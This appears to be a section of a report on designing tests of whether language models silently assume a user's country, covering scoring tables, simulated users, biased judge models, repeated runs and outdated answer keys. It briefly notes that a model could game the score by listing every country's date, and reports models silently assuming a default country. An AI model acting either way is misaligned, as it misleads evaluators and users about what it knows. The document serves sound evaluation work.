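The next table shows how five invented models would score. Two guess the country from the language, choosing the United States for English, Germany for German and India for Hindi. For now, suppose users always correct a model that names the wrong country.

| What the model does | Final correctness | Silent assumptions | Unnecessary questions | Average turns |
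|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always silently assumes the US, even if the profile gives another country | 10 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Silently guesses from the language unless the profile gives a country | 15 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Guesses from the language in the same way, but names the country | 18 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 1.22 |
| Always asks for the country | 18 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 2.00 |
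| Asks only when the country matters and is missing | 18 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 1.33 |

The model that always assumes the United States is right in more than half of the conversations. Six of its ten correct answers come from the control, and the other four go to users in Berlin, because the German tax year also ends on 31 December. The US default score from Mor-Lan and colleagues subtracts the average effect of such coincidences, while the score for silent assumptions used here shows them directly. Testers should also report final correctness separately for each of the three kinds of conversation.

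A model could get full marks by listing every country's date, so testers should record how many countries each reply covers. They should also decide whether to count all groups of users equally or weight them by size, since weighting by size can hide poor results for small groups.

A real test would need many such items on different subjects. Some should include a misleading clue, such as an internet connection from Sydney when the user is a Londoner on holiday there.

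### Simulated users who help too much

In the table, naming an assumed country takes fewer turns than asking and works as well, but only because the simulated users notice every wrong country. If they noticed only half of them, the model that names its guess would get 16.5 of the 18 conversations right on average. That may be closer to reality, since people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues said they had noticed only about half of the mistakes they saw. Testers could measure how often people notice a wrong country and have the simulated users notice at the same rate.

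Simulated users also tend to volunteer information. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulators often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer might just say they need help with a return "under Sarah".

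In the country test, if the simulator opened with "I live in Germany", the model being tested would no longer have to infer the country or ask for it. Testers can prevent this by writing the first message in advance. A simple program can then answer expected questions, replying "Germany" to "Which country do you pay tax in?" and "I just want to know when it ends" to "Could you give me more details?" Testers would need a language model only for unexpected questions.

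Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulator, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also found that the agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real people aged 18 to 34 by an average of 13.0 percentage points for speakers of standard American English, 15.6 for people in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. Simulators may therefore be least realistic for some of the people a country test most needs to represent.

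*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) notes that people often leave when they get confused or lose trust, while simulators usually continue until they reach their goal. A test in which simulated users never give up will therefore underestimate the harm of asking extra questions.

It is possible to do without a simulator. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, gave agents complete and incomplete versions of 48 tasks. If an agent asked for clarification, the researchers estimated its result from its average on the complete version:

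estimated success = success on the incomplete version if the agent doesn't ask, or average success on the complete version if it does

For the tax question, a model that asked for clarification would get the score it achieves when the profile names the country. This method takes little effort and treats every model alike, but it assumes that any question would get the user to supply all the missing information, so "Could you give me more details?" would earn as much as "Which country do you pay tax in?"

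Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the models rank in the same order. For the country test, some of these people should live outside the countries usually associated with their language.

### Judges with defaults of their own

A program can check a date against the answer key, but testers often use a language model to judge whether a reply names a country or asks for one. That model may have its own default. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had six models rate images of American and Chinese food, clothes and buildings, and compared the ratings with those of people from each culture. Where the two groups disagreed, the models' ratings tended to be closer to one group's, and telling a model to judge as an American or Chinese person only partly changed this. Overall, the models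 leaned towards the Chinese ratings, partly because they rarely gave low marks, so a judge's bias isn't always towards American views.

Those ratings were matters of taste, but model judges also miss mistakes that local people notice. In *JuICE* (2026), people from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and language errors in models' writing. No model judge found more than 48% of those errors.

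The language of a reply can also affect its score. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that model judges gave the same content different scores in different languages. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), most judges preferred an English answer to one in another language, whichever was correct. A difference between a model's English and Hindi scores could therefore come from the judge rather than the replies.

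A judge model catches more wrong answers when it is told what the user meant. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge 96 wrong answers, with access to the data and an explanation of each field. It accepted 42 of them when it wasn't told which reading the user intended, and none when it was. All 42 gave a figure that was true under another reading without saying so, just as "31 December" is true in another country. But when told the intended reading, the judge also rejected 23 of 61 acceptable answers, so its verdicts still need checking.

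In the country test, the judge should be told where the hidden user pays tax and the correct date. The judge can just record the dates and countries a reply mentions and whether the reply asks a question, rather than decide whether the reply is good. A program can then calculate the scores. Speakers of each language should check a sample.

### Repeated runs and changing laws

The same model can ask for the user's country in one run and guess it in the next, just as ChatGPT's first recommendation often changed between identical runs in Żatuchin's test. If a model asks half the time, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way after ten runs of one conversation, and about 10 after 100 runs. Extra runs make the result for that question more precise, but testing whether the behaviour extends to other subjects requires more questions.

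An average can also hide unreliable behaviour. The *AM-BENCH* study by Huang and colleagues gives the example of two agents that each succeed a third of the time when every task is run three times. One succeeds once on every task, while the other succeeds every time on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. Reporting the share of tasks a model gets right in every run distinguishes the two.

The answer key can go out of date as well. In July 2024, India raised its tax on long-term gains from shares from 10% to 12.5%. In the study by Yadav and colleagues, GPT-4.1, whose training data ended before the change, applied the old rule. It got the tax right in all five runs when the prompt included the current rule, and in none of five when it didn't.

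When a law has changed, a test that simply marks the old answer wrong confuses outdated knowledge with assuming the wrong country. The answer key should include the previous answer, the date of the change and an official source, so that testers can count "right country, old law" separately. Someone also has to check the key before each round of testing, because tax allowances, for example, may change every year even though the dates of the tax year rarely do.
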